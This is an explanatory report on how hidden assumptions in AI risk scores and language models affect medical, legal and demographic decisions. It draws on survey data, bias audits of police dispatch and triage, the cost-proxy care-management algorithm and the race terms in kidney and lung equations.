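# Relying on AI in medical, legal and demographic judgements, and testing it for hidden assumptions

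## What is an embedded assumption, and what does it mean to rely on one?

Doctors, lawyers, judges and public officials use artificial intelligence (AI) to help make decisions about individual people. Hospital software estimates which patients will get worse overnight. Some courts receive a score for how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Some lawyers ask a chatbot about a contract before advising a client. Many of these are high-stakes decisions, meaning they can seriously affect a person's health, liberty, legal status, income or access to services.

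An embedded assumption is an unstated condition that a system's output depends on. Nobody need ever have believed it. It may come from the column of data an engineer picked, or from a detail the user forgot to type. Every useful tool has some embedded assumptions. A bathroom scale, for example, gives the right weight only on a level floor. An assumption causes trouble when it is false for the person in question and the reader of the output has no sign of that.

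### Risk scores and language models

A risk score is a number that expresses how likely a particular outcome is for one person. The developer (the organisation that makes the system) collects records of past cases with known outcomes, such as 50,000 hospital stays with a note of which patients died within thirty days. The developer chooses the inputs, such as age, blood pressure and earlier diagnoses, and a computer searches for the formula that best reproduces the known outcomes from them. The formula then gives each new patient a probability or a grade from 1 to 10. The deployer (the organisation that uses the system) often sets a cut-off above which, for example, a nurse visits or a "high risk" label appears in the patient's file. The score estimates only that outcome and uses only those inputs, so it does not take into account a patient's remark that she feels worse than last time.

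Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on an enormous body of writing to predict the next word or fragment of a word. They then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, until it responds usefully to questions. The model builds an answer one fragment at a time, usually with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. Such models are a form of general-purpose AI, which the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Companies also connect these models to professional libraries. OpenEvidence, a tool for American clinicians, draws on medical journals, and Westlaw's research assistant draws on case law. The user decides each time which facts about a case to mention, and the model produces a fluent answer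 from whatever it receives.

### Five kinds of assumption

Embedded assumptions enter a system at different points, and the point of entry largely determines how a tester can find them.

- **Target: what the system predicts.** A health programme that wants to find the sickest patients may use a score that predicts their medical costs. Cost is then a proxy target, a measurable quantity that a system predicts in place of the one the decision is about.
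- **Population: whom the data describe.** A rural court may use a score whose developer fitted it to defendants from large cities.
- **Coding of inputs: how race, sex or age enter the calculation.** An equation that multiplies its result by a fixed number for Black patients depends, for a patient of mixed descent, on which box a clerk ticked.
- **Defaults: facts filled in because the user left them out.** A chatbot may answer a question about the deadline for suing an employer with the rule for California, when the employee worked in Ontario.
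- **Values: how a missed case weighs against a false alarm.** A hospital alarm that sounds at a predicted risk of 10 per cent treats a missed infection as nine times as bad as a needless alarm.

The nine in the last example comes from a short calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the infection, *M* the harm of missing it and *F* the harm of a false alarm. Staying silent causes an average harm of *p* × *M*, and raising an alarm causes an average harm of (1 − *p*) × *F*. The alarm is the better choice when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). The cut-off should therefore be 50 per cent if the two errors are equally bad, 10 per cent if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 1 per cent if it is ninety-nine times as bad. Any choice of cut-off implies a ratio between the two harms, even when an engineer just leaves the software's usual setting of 50 per cent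 in place. A language model shows no cut-off, but its advice also implies a ratio. "See a doctor if it persists" and "go to the emergency department now" imply very different ratios for the same symptom.

Defaults are the kind of embedded assumption most typical of language models, although risk scores have them too. Many programs, for example, insert an average or normal value when a blood test is missing. Fialkow (2026), in *AI and the problem of plausible answers*, notes that when someone asks whether a symptom is serious, a chatbot has to supply a time frame, a severity, how long the problem has lasted, how likely it is to worsen, and what the person is prepared to do next. The deciding fact may be whether this episode differs from earlier ones. An experienced clinician would ask about this, but Fialkow argues that chatbots do not reliably ask unless the user directs them to, and users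 often do not know that they should. Fialkow is an American employment lawyer writing from experience, without measurements, so the essay is better evidence that the problem exists than of how often it occurs in current models.

### Errors, noise and averages

A factual error is different from an embedded assumption. Two of Fialkow's examples of factual errors are a misstated threshold and a confusion between how soon a drug works and how long it lasts. Those statements are false for every patient, and a pharmacist with a reference book can catch them. "Two tablets every six hours" may agree with every reference book and still depend on the patient being an adult with a healthy liver. A reviewer has to compare the answer with the patient to catch that assumption.

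Random variation is also different from an embedded assumption. Suppose a doctor asks a language model the same question ten times, and eight answers recommend one treatment while two recommend another. Nothing about the patient has changed, so the difference is noise. Repeating the question reveals this noise, but it doesn't reveal an assumption that all ten answers share, and their agreement can even look like confirmation. The two can overlap, because an assumption can itself vary at random. For example, seven answers might assume the patient is an adult while three ask for the patient's age.

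The hardest case is an assumption that is right on average but wrong for the person in front of you. Suppose a score puts 1,000 patients at a 20 per cent risk of returning to hospital, and 200 of them do return. The score is well calibrated, meaning that predicted risk matches observed frequency. Now suppose that half of these patients live alone, and that 35 per cent of them return, compared with only 5 per cent of the others. The total is still 200 (175 plus 25), but 20 per cent is wrong for both halves. If the score has no input for living alone, a check of its overall calibration won't reveal this. A doctor who knows that the patient lives alone has a good reason to depart from the 20 per cent estimate.

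A risk score misleads about a particular patient when something knowable about the patient places them in a group with a different rate. A patient with a 20 per cent risk who stays well does not show that the score was wrong, since it implied that four in five such patients would. Not every personal detail justifies departing from the average, however. People can find something special about almost any case, and a professional who adjusts for details that make no difference will do worse than the score.

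Fialkow points out that a language model's answer may rest on what is typical for most people but read as a statement about the user's own situation. A risk score is at least given as a percentage, which reminds the reader that it describes a group.

### What reliance means

Relying on an AI output means letting it influence a decision, and people can do this to different degrees. A lawyer who uses a chatbot's list of cases as a starting point and then reads each case relies on the list a little, mainly not to leave out relevant cases, while one who pastes it into a court filing without checking it relies on it completely. Anyone who relies on an output also relies on its embedded assumptions, whether or not they know about them.

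Over-reliance is following an output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Suppose a system is right in 90 cases out of 100. A doctor who follows it every time over-relies in ten cases and under-relies in none. A colleague who rejects it every time under-relies in ninety. A third doctor, who rejects twenty of the correct outputs and follows all the rest, does both. These counts can only be made afterwards, by someone who knows which outputs were right. The doctor does not know that at the time, so a single bad outcome is weak evidence about whether the reliance was reasonable, and judging it takes many cases.

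Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, or to miss what the machine does not flag. For example, a doctor might sign off a suggested diagnosis after a glance, or a radiologist might look less closely at the parts of a scan that the software left unmarked. The second form is harder to notice because there is no suggestion to question. Researchers have measured automation bias in experiments with professionals. It is one cause of over-reliance, but over-reliance can happen without it. A careful reviewer who checks every sentence of an answer against good sources may still be misled by a faulty assumption that none of the sentences state.

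### Demographic judgements

The term "demographic judgement" covers two activities. The first is inferring a person's age, race or origin, as when software estimates age from a photograph of a face, or ethnicity from a surname and an address. The second is judging people by group, which means treating a fact about a group's average as a fact about one of its members. A single system can do both. If a chatbot's advice changes because the client's name suggests a particular ethnic background, the model has in effect inferred a group and then applied a generalisation about it, and the answer may show neither step.

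### How many professionals use AI at work

Surveys usually measure use, which is easier to ask about than reliance. Surveys of American doctors consistently find that most now use AI. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which polled 1,692 doctors in January and February 2026, gives a headline figure of 81 per cent. This combines the 72 per cent who used at least one AI application with another 9 per cent who were unsure which ones their practice offered. The 72 per cent is therefore the figure to compare with 38 per cent in 2023 and 48 per cent in 2024. Part of that rise may be due to the questionnaire, which listed 17 applications in 2026, up from 15.

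O'Reilly (2026) reports in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* that 39 per cent of doctors used AI to summarise medical research and standards of care, the most common use. Some 30 per cent used it to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, 28 per cent for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 28 per cent to summarise patients' charts. Only 17 per cent used it to help with diagnosis.

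The "summaries" probably include a good deal of help with decisions, since a doctor who looks up the treatment for an unfamiliar disease could easily tick "summaries of medical research" on a questionnaire. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital studied how 950,000 American doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners used OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026, when they sent it 270 million queries. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, 51.9 per cent of queries concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management, and 13.9 per cent concerned diagnosis. The researchers used a language model to sort the queries, so these shares also depend on embedded assumptions. The clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty, where they are least likely to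 spot a default that a specialist would question.

Doctors' use of AI has probably grown since the AMA's survey. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that more than half of the doctors in a November 2026 survey used AI daily. The survey came from Doximity, an online network for doctors that itself offers AI tools.

Surveys of lawyers report headline figures for AI use ranging from 48 to 94 per cent. The top figure is from *Scaling up*, by LexisNexis, which sells AI research tools and surveyed 543 legal professionals in the United Kingdom in mid-2026. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) surveyed more than 700 lawyers. The figures are lower when the question is stricter. In Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), 70 per cent of American law-firm lawyers used AI at least once a week, and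 47 per cent used it three or more times a week, up from 27 per cent a year earlier.

The lowest headline figures come from surveys of 2022 law graduates by the National Association for Law Placement and its sister foundation, which study legal careers. Mach (2026), in *New survey finds just over half of lawyers who graduated in 2022*, reports that 54 per cent of 409 Canadian graduates used AI daily or regularly for specific tasks, compared with 48 per cent in a companion study of American graduates. Another 30 per cent of the Canadians had AI tools but rarely used them. Including them brings the Canadian total to 84 per cent, almost exactly Bloomberg Law's figure, so much of the disagreement between surveys may come from different definitions of use. Among the Canadians who used AI in law firms, 57 per cent used it to compile and synthesise information, 54 per cent for legal research and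 41 per cent to draft documents.

Judges use AI less often. In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues sent a questionnaire to a random sample of 502 American federal judges for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), and 112 replied. Just over 60 per cent of those had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4 per cent did so weekly or daily, and 38.4 per cent never had. Legal research was the most common task, at 30 per cent, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5 per cent. With 112 replies, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, and the error could be larger because judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. There is less evidence on state courts. The National Center for State Courts surveyed federal and state judges who were early adopters of AI, so its report gives no rate of use. According to Law360's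 *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, these judges found AI most helpful for administrative work such as drafting speeches, and some also used it to summarise long filings or draft written work.

The federal survey also leaves out one of the two kinds of system described above. Jaitley and colleagues asked about twelve named products, from ChatGPT to Westlaw's research assistant, all built on language models. A judge who uses none of the twelve but reads a computed risk score in a defendant's file would count as never having used AI.

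## In which decisions do hidden assumptions do the most harm?

Hidden assumptions do the most harm in decisions with severe consequences that are hard to undo, and in cases that could reasonably go either way. The harm grows when one system handles thousands of cases, when nobody learns what the right answer was, when the person affected has no practical way to object, and when the reviewer has no independent way to check. A decision to jail a defendant before trial has most of these features, while a letter confirming an appointment has almost none.

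### A simple estimate

A rough estimate shows where most of these features come in:

*Wrong decisions = uses × share of cases where the assumption is false × share of those where it changes the decision × share of those that nobody catches*

Suppose a hospital uses a program 10,000 times a year to help decide which patients can go home, and the program assumes that each patient has someone at home to look after them. If the assumption is wrong for 5 per cent of patients (500) and changes the decision for 20 per cent of those (100), and staff miss 60 per cent of the changed decisions, the hospital will send home 60 people a year who should have stayed.

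If 60 wrong decisions are spread evenly over 10,000 patients, each patient has a risk of 0.6 per cent. But suppose the 500 patients without help at home are all recent refugees, and the hospital treats no other refugees. Then 12 per cent of the refugees get a wrong decision, and no other patients do. The total may also be too low, because the 60 per cent of errors that staff miss is an average over all patients. If the refugees all speak through an interpreter, and staff miss 90 per cent of the errors in such cases, the hospital makes 90 wrong decisions instead of 60.

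Each safeguard reduces a different factor. Restricting the program to certain wards reduces how often it is used. Asking about help at home, or excluding patients whom the program does not fit, reduces the share of cases where the assumption is false. If a nurse decides the borderline cases without seeing the output, the assumption changes fewer decisions. Review, appeals and follow-up calls reduce the share of mistakes that nobody catches. Because the factors multiply, halving any one halves the total, so a hospital can start with whichever is easiest to halve.

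### Severity and irreversibility

The estimate counts every wrong decision equally, but some are much worse than others. One example is emergency triage, where staff sort patients by urgency. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) note in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* that overrating a patient's urgency misallocates scarce resources, while underrating it endangers people who cannot wait.

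Irreversibility also matters because checks on an irreversible decision have to come before it takes effect. When an insurer wrongly refuses a payment, a successful appeal three weeks later undoes much of the harm, but when a heart attack is missed, only a check within hours helps.

### Ambiguity and the police dispatch audit

A false assumption has little effect when the facts of a case settle the answer. The most direct evidence comes from *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which gave 11 language models transcripts of invented emergency calls and asked for a priority level on a five-point version of a scale that American dispatch centres use. Level 1 calls need no police officer, level 4 calls need officers immediately, and level 5 calls need specialised personnel.

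The researchers wrote 15 pairs of calls, five each for cues of religion, race and gender. In the religion pairs, only one version mentioned Islamic dress or a Muslim name. In the race pairs, the caller either described the suspect as a Black man or gave no racial description. The gender pairs compared a woman with a man in the same role. Each model rated each version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin Chinese, with varying opening and closing phrases, for a total of 19,800 ratings.

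For each model, pair and language, Guey and colleagues subtracted one version's average rating from the other's. Ignoring direction, the difference averaged 0.015 of a level for the six pairs that described violence under way, such as a stabbing or a hostage-taking. It averaged 0.207 for the other nine, which included loitering, an abandoned bag and a stranger following the caller home. Moving about one call in five by one level would produce a difference of that size. All 34 differences of half a level or more came from these nine pairs.

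The size of the effect also depended on the group and the language:

| Cue | English | Mandarin | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious appearance | 0.210 | 0.176 | 0.193 |
| Gender | 0.079 | 0.154 | 0.117 |
| Race | 0.109 | 0.055 | 0.082 |

*Average difference in priority level, ignoring direction, over the five pairs for each cue.*

The overall averages for the two languages were almost the same (0.133 and 0.128), but the gender effect was twice as large in Mandarin and the race effect twice as large in English. Models differed more, from 0.033 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to 0.269 for DeepSeek V3.2.

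The direction of the effect did not follow a simple stereotype. A Muslim cue raised the priority of an abandoned bag in the subway by 0.385 levels in English and 0.227 in Mandarin. The same kind of cue lowered the priority of a man loitering near a monument by 0.233 and 0.261, mainly because of a few models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered it by 1.667 in English and 2 in Mandarin. When a caller reported a stranger following them home, models gave women higher priority than men, by 0.267 in English and 0.368 in Mandarin. Describing the stranger as Black lowered the priority by 0.220 in English, while the 0.110 drop in Mandarin could be chance. This last error puts the caller at risk, because they may wait longer for help.

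The audit can't fully separate the effect of ambiguity from that of violence, because all six clear-cut calls were also violent. One of the nine others, about a woman asking shoppers for directions, was hardly ambiguous. The race pairs had no version with a white suspect, so some of the effect may come from mentioning race at all. The audit measured differences between versions but didn't establish which rating was correct.

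Still, ambiguity is probably the right explanation, since it also matters in tasks that don't involve demographics. *AMEL* (2026) tested how earlier messages in a conversation sway a model's judgement of a new item, in tasks such as reviewing code and moderating content. The effect was largest on ambiguous items, about half as large on clearly good ones and absent on clearly bad ones. Human dispatchers show a similar pattern. Guey and colleagues cite a study of 515,155 police calls in which dispatchers correctly classified 93 per cent of in-progress incidents and 83 per cent of the rest.

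Other tests have found much less demographic bias. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) covered 11 models and ten fields, including criminal justice. Changing a demographic detail altered 2.2 per cent of decisions on average, below the study's 5 per cent noise threshold. Cues about authority altered 5.8 per cent. An average can hide a large effect in a few borderline cases, so deployers should check those cases separately.

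### Scale

A doctor's mistaken belief about one kind of patient affects only that doctor's patients, and other doctors may not share it. A model repeats its error wherever people use it. Suppose ten employers each reject half of all applicants. If they decide independently, about one applicant in 1,000 is rejected by all ten. If they all follow the same model, half of the applicants are, even though the total number of rejections is the same.

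Models from different companies can reject the same job applicants. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten models choose between pairs of invented applicants in 76 occupations. They compared each finished model with its base version, which had learned only to predict text. The share of applicants rejected by all ten models was 5.6 per cent for the base versions and 17.3 per cent for the finished ones. For the finished models, this share ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent across demographic groups, mainly because of age. Some of this agreement is welcome, since the finished models also gave more weight to qualifications.

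Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much a shared system adds to the problem. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether using one algorithm for every decision raises the risk of shutting people out everywhere. A single correction can also remove a shared error everywhere, but only if somebody notices the error.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Sometimes a decision prevents anyone from collecting the evidence that would show it was wrong. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and *The Selective Labels Problem* illustrates it with bail. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that defendant, so it can't check whether those it jailed would have returned.

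Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants and 105 of them fail to return. Had all 1,000 been released, the failure rate would have been between 10.5 per cent, if all 300 jailed defendants had returned, and 40.5 per cent, if none had. The court's records are consistent with any rate in that range. If a score wrongly rates 100 of the jailed defendants as dangerous, the error can't be found in those records.

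D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the same problem as a student while advising a company that made small loans. If a loan officer had approved a borrower whom the model would have refused, the repayment record showed whether the officer was right. If the officer had refused someone whom the model would have approved, there was no repayment record to check. D'Amour points out that the visible errors mostly cost the lender money, while the invisible ones harm the applicant. The lender therefore has more reason to fix the errors it can see.

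A trial can recover part of the missing information. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that randomly assigns AI advice to some cases. The results show whether the advice makes human decisions more or less accurate, even though some outcomes stay hidden. They give only a range for how accurate the AI would be alone. In the example above, suppose the AI would have released 80 of the 300 jailed defendants. Only those 80 create uncertainty in a comparison between the AI and the judges, because both chose jail for the other 220.

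This problem also arises in clinics when doctors don't order tests. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, explain that developers often record untested patients as healthy. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 with a disease, and doctors' tests find 80 of them in one group but only 50 in the other. The records then show rates of 8 and 5 per cent. A model trained on those records may underestimate the second group's risk. Doctors who follow it will then order even fewer tests for that group, and the next set of records will miss more cases. Chang and colleagues prove that no gap in accuracy arises if the groups are alike both in their recorded features and in how those features relate to disease, because the model then can't tell the groups apart, but real groups of patients are rarely that similar.

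A missed disease can at least show up later. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital. They used a model to find patients at high risk of a heart attack whom doctors had not tested. Within thirty days, these patients had serious heart problems at rates well above the level at which guidelines recommend testing, and a third of those events led to death. High-risk patients who happened to arrive during shifts when doctors tested more had 34.7 per cent fewer deaths over the following year. A model trained on the doctors' test results could repeat their errors.

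When a judge jails a defendant by mistake, no later event reveals it the way a heart attack can reveal a medical mistake. Researchers can compare strict judges with lenient ones where courts assign cases more or less at random, but this gives evidence about groups, not about any particular defendant. Forecasts of recovery from brain injury involve both hidden outcomes and irreversible decisions. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes how treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed. For the other patients, it compares the model's forecasts with experts' guesses about what would have happened, which may rest on the same assumptions as the original decisions.

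### Objecting and checking

People affected by a decision often know facts that the system lacks, so they can catch errors that no reviewer would, but most never object. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* covers private plans within Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. Insurers refused 4.1 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients and doctors appealed only 11.5 per cent of the refusals, but 80.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

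That works out at about 380,000 successful appeals and 3.6 million refusals that nobody challenged. People probably appeal their strongest cases, so the success rate for the rest would be lower. But if even one in ten of the unchallenged refusals was wrong, that would be another 360,000 wrong refusals, almost as many as were overturned on appeal. These figures cover all refusals, whether or not software played a part. Medicare is also testing AI for approving some treatments in advance, and *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports complaints from both doctors and patients.

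A reviewer needs information beyond the AI's output. A triage nurse can look at the patient, and a lawyer can open the case that a chatbot cites. An official who sees only a score and the data behind it can check that the data were entered correctly, but not the assumptions behind the score. Asking a second model helps less than it seems to, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time.

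### Four tasks, ranked

Laws such as the EU's AI Act list high-risk uses largely by field, but the features above can differ widely within a field. The following ranking runs from most to least sensitive.

When a young asylum applicant has no papers, an official has to decide whether they are under 18. A wrong decision can place a child in accommodation with adults. A 17-year-old and a 19-year-old can look alike, and software that estimates age from a face also makes errors. Often no document ever turns up to settle the question. The applicant may not speak the language or have a lawyer, and the official has little independent evidence to check against.

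A **bail recommendation** can lead a judge to jail a defendant, who can then lose a job or a home within days. The court never sees how the defendant would have behaved if released, so it can't tell whether the recommendation was wrong. Bail ranks below age assessment because the defendant usually has a hearing, often with a lawyer, and the judge can hear facts that the score leaves out.

**Emergency triage.** A single error here can kill, so anyone who gives irreversibility the most weight would rank triage first. It comes third here because a nurse can examine the patient, the patient or a relative can speak up, and serious mistakes often become visible within hours. Still, the AI may be biased. Lee and colleagues took real emergency records and made up to twelve versions of each patient, changing only sex and race. The urgency ratings differed by sex, and more so in some racial groups.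 The study tested models such as GPT-4o, which newer ones have since replaced.

**A clinic letter** ranks low because the doctor who signs it usually knows the patient, and the patient can phone about a mistake. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) found demographic bias when models made decisions but not when they summarised text, which is closer to drafting a letter. A letter that changes a dose or leaves out a follow-up test should rank much higher.

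### Can low-stakes uses do more harm in total?

Wrong bail decisions can do more harm in total than wrong hospital letters, even though hospitals send far more letters than courts make bail decisions. Suppose software drafts 10 million letters a year, an assumption is false in 1 per cent of them, it changes something the patient acts on in 5 per cent of those, and half of the resulting errors go unnoticed. That leaves 2,500 wrong letters. If each leads to a ten-minute phone call, patients lose about 17 days in total. Sixty wrong bail decisions that each keep someone in jail for 20 days add up to 1,200 days, and a day in jail is much worse than a day on the phone.

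The answer changes if a few of the letters do serious harm. If one in 100 of the wrong letters leads somebody to miss a necessary cancer test, 25 people will miss one, and the letters may well do more harm than the bail decisions. Across the 270 million queries that clinicians sent OpenEvidence, one seriously harmful answer in a million would mean 270 such answers. The objection is right about uses that are usually harmless but occasionally dangerous.

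Small harms can also add up for the same people. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents invented identities and had them make everyday choices, such as whether to book childcare through a website or by text message. They found 506 situations in which the choices differed by race, gender identity or political views. They searched for such cases and rewrote scenarios that showed no difference, so the number does not indicate how common the problem is. But some of the differences ran in a consistent direction. Across 20 situations, agents playing Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 57.4 per cent for White, Black and Asian characters. An assistant that makes hundreds of such choices for one person could steer that person away from official services,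 even if no single choice looks worth reviewing.

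## How do assumptions enter medical judgements?

Medicine offers some of the best evidence on embedded assumptions, because hospital records let researchers compare a prediction with what later happened to the patient. In the cases below, false assumptions entered through the choice of what to predict, the coding of race in an equation, and the links language models learned between illnesses and kinds of people.

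### Predicting cost in place of illness

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to patients with complicated needs. Because places are expensive, hospitals use software to choose the patients. In the 2010s, one widely used product ranked patients by their predicted medical costs for the coming year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital, together with their later bills, diagnoses and test results. The hospital automatically put forward anyone at or above the 97th percentile. It referred others above the 55th to their own doctors, who decided whether the programme would help.

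The software did not use race as an input, but it could still disadvantage Black patients. Suppose two people have the same diabetes and the same heart failure. One sees a cardiologist every three months, and the care costs $12,000 a year. The other can't get time off work and misses appointments, so her care costs $9,000. A program that forecasts costs perfectly will rank the second patient lower, although she is just as ill. In the hospital's data, care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All of these patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues considered other explanations, including transport, work, distrust of hospitals and doctors' treatment of Black patients.

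This product would have passed an ordinary accuracy check. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so the score was well calibrated for cost. The researchers found the problem by comparing the health of patients with equal scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney results. The comparison worked because the researchers had a measure of illness that the software was not designed to predict.

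The researchers then estimated how the bias affected selection by running a simulation. They repeatedly replaced a White patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The second figure comes only from this simulation, though people often quote it as the result of correcting the software. The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data and measured the Black share of the 3 per cent of patients that each model ranked highest. It was 14.1 per cent for the model that predicted total cost, 21.0 per cent for one that predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7 per cent for one that predicted active chronic conditions. Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions therefore nearly doubled the Black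 share, a much smaller increase than the one in the simulation.

Doctors corrected very little of this. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and the difference could easily be chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health in each band would have given 26.9 per cent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They planned to build the change into a later version. This is good evidence that a better target would choose sicker patients, though nobody had yet shown that it improved their care.

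Other parts of American health care still use formulas that predict cost. Medicare, for example, pays private insurers more for members with higher predicted spending. The formula is meant to predict spending, but past spending also reflects who had trouble getting care. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* describes two ways of adjusting the formula, tested on records of more than 4.3 million people. Both made payments fairer without making the predictions less accurate.

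### The race coefficient in kidney tests

Kidneys filter waste from the blood, and doctors judge how well they work by how much they filter per minute. Measuring this directly takes hours, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The result is the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size. An eGFR that stays below 60 for three months means chronic kidney disease. In the United States, a patient can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant when their eGFR is 20 or below.

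From 2009 many laboratories used an equation that raised the result by 15.9 per cent if the patient was Black. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, it reads:

*eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black*

A 55-year-old man has a creatinine of 3.6, which is four times 0.9. Four to the power −1.209 is 0.187, and 0.993 to the power 55 is 0.680. Multiplying 141 by both gives 17.9, which is low enough for him to start accruing waiting time for a transplant. If a clerk has recorded him as Black, the last step raises the figure to 20.8, which is too high, although the blood sample is the same.

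The 2021 equation has no race term and slightly different constants:

*eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age*

It gives this man 19.1, whatever his race. The change can also work the other way, as a second man of the same age with slightly better kidneys shows:

| Man aged 55 | 2009, not Black | 2009, Black | 2021, anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine 3.6 | 17.9 | 20.8 | 19.1 |
| Creatinine 3.4 | 19.2 | 22.3 | 20.5 |

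*eGFR under the two equations. Waiting time for a transplant can start at 20 or below.*

A Black man with a creatinine of 3.6 qualifies under the new equation but did not under the old one, while a White man with a creatinine of 3.4 has lost the eligibility he had under the old equation.

The coefficient was based on data from the studies used to build the equation, in which Black participants filtered more blood on average than other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex. Researchers often attributed this to greater muscle mass, but the evidence for that was thin. Critics objected that race is a social category covering people of very different ancestry. The coefficient also made kidneys look healthier in a group with an unusually high rate of kidney failure. In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended the equation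 without race.

The switch lowered estimates for Black patients and raised them for everyone else, so more Black patients met the thresholds for a diagnosis, a specialist referral or a place in the transplant queue. The American transplant network stopped hospitals from using race-based estimates in 2022, and in 2023 it began to backdate the waiting time of Black candidates whom the old formula had delayed. By March 2024, more than 14,000 of them had gained waiting time, about two years on average. A lower estimate can also be a disadvantage. Doctors should not give the diabetes drug metformin below an eGFR of 30, and when the estimate is low they reduce the doses of many other drugs and turn away would-be kidney donors.

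Removing race also reversed the typical error for Black patients, leaving its size about the same, and increased it for everyone else. The equation's developers compared both versions with directly measured filtration. The 2009 version overestimated filtration by a median of 3.7 units in Black participants and 0.5 in others. The 2021 version underestimated it by 3.6 in Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 in others. Which version is better depends partly on whether a missed diagnosis is worse than an unnecessary one. Measuring cystatin C as well as creatinine makes this choice matter less. Cystatin C is a blood protein that depends less on muscle than creatinine does, and an equation that uses both substances without race was more accurate than one using creatinine alone.

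*Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost*, which modelled hospital use by patients on Medicaid, the American programme for people with low incomes, explains why removing race from a model could worsen its underestimates of risk for minority patients. Records of past care can understate the risk of minority patients who had trouble getting care, and including race may partly correct for this. Leaving race out also does not guarantee equal accuracy. In *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, an academic organisation cited several studies and warned that the SOFA score, which adds up points for failing organs and has no race input, mispredicts deaths among Black and White patients in a way likely to divert resources from Black patients.

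Lung tests had a similar adjustment. A technician measures how much air a patient can blow out and divides it by the amount expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. Many machines lowered the expected amount by 10 to 15 per cent for Black patients. If a man blows out 2.8 litres and the unadjusted expectation is 4 litres, he scores 70 per cent, a possible sign of disease. With the expectation lowered by 15 per cent, to 3.4 litres, he scores 82 per cent, which looks normal. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended equations without race. These can help Black patients get a diagnosis or disability payments, but can also rule them out for physically demanding jobs or for surgery.

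*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes how the National Football League applied race-based norms to dementia tests, which made it harder for Black former players to qualify for concussion payments. The league later announced that it would stop using these norms.

### What language models associate with a patient

Even after a medical equation is changed, language models can still learn the old version from decades of textbooks and articles that describe race adjustments as normal practice. *Same child, different risk* cites research by Omiye and colleagues in which four commercial models repeated discredited claims about race in medicine. A doctor who asks a chatbot to calculate a kidney result could therefore get an answer that uses the old race coefficient, and not notice unless the chatbot shows its arithmetic.

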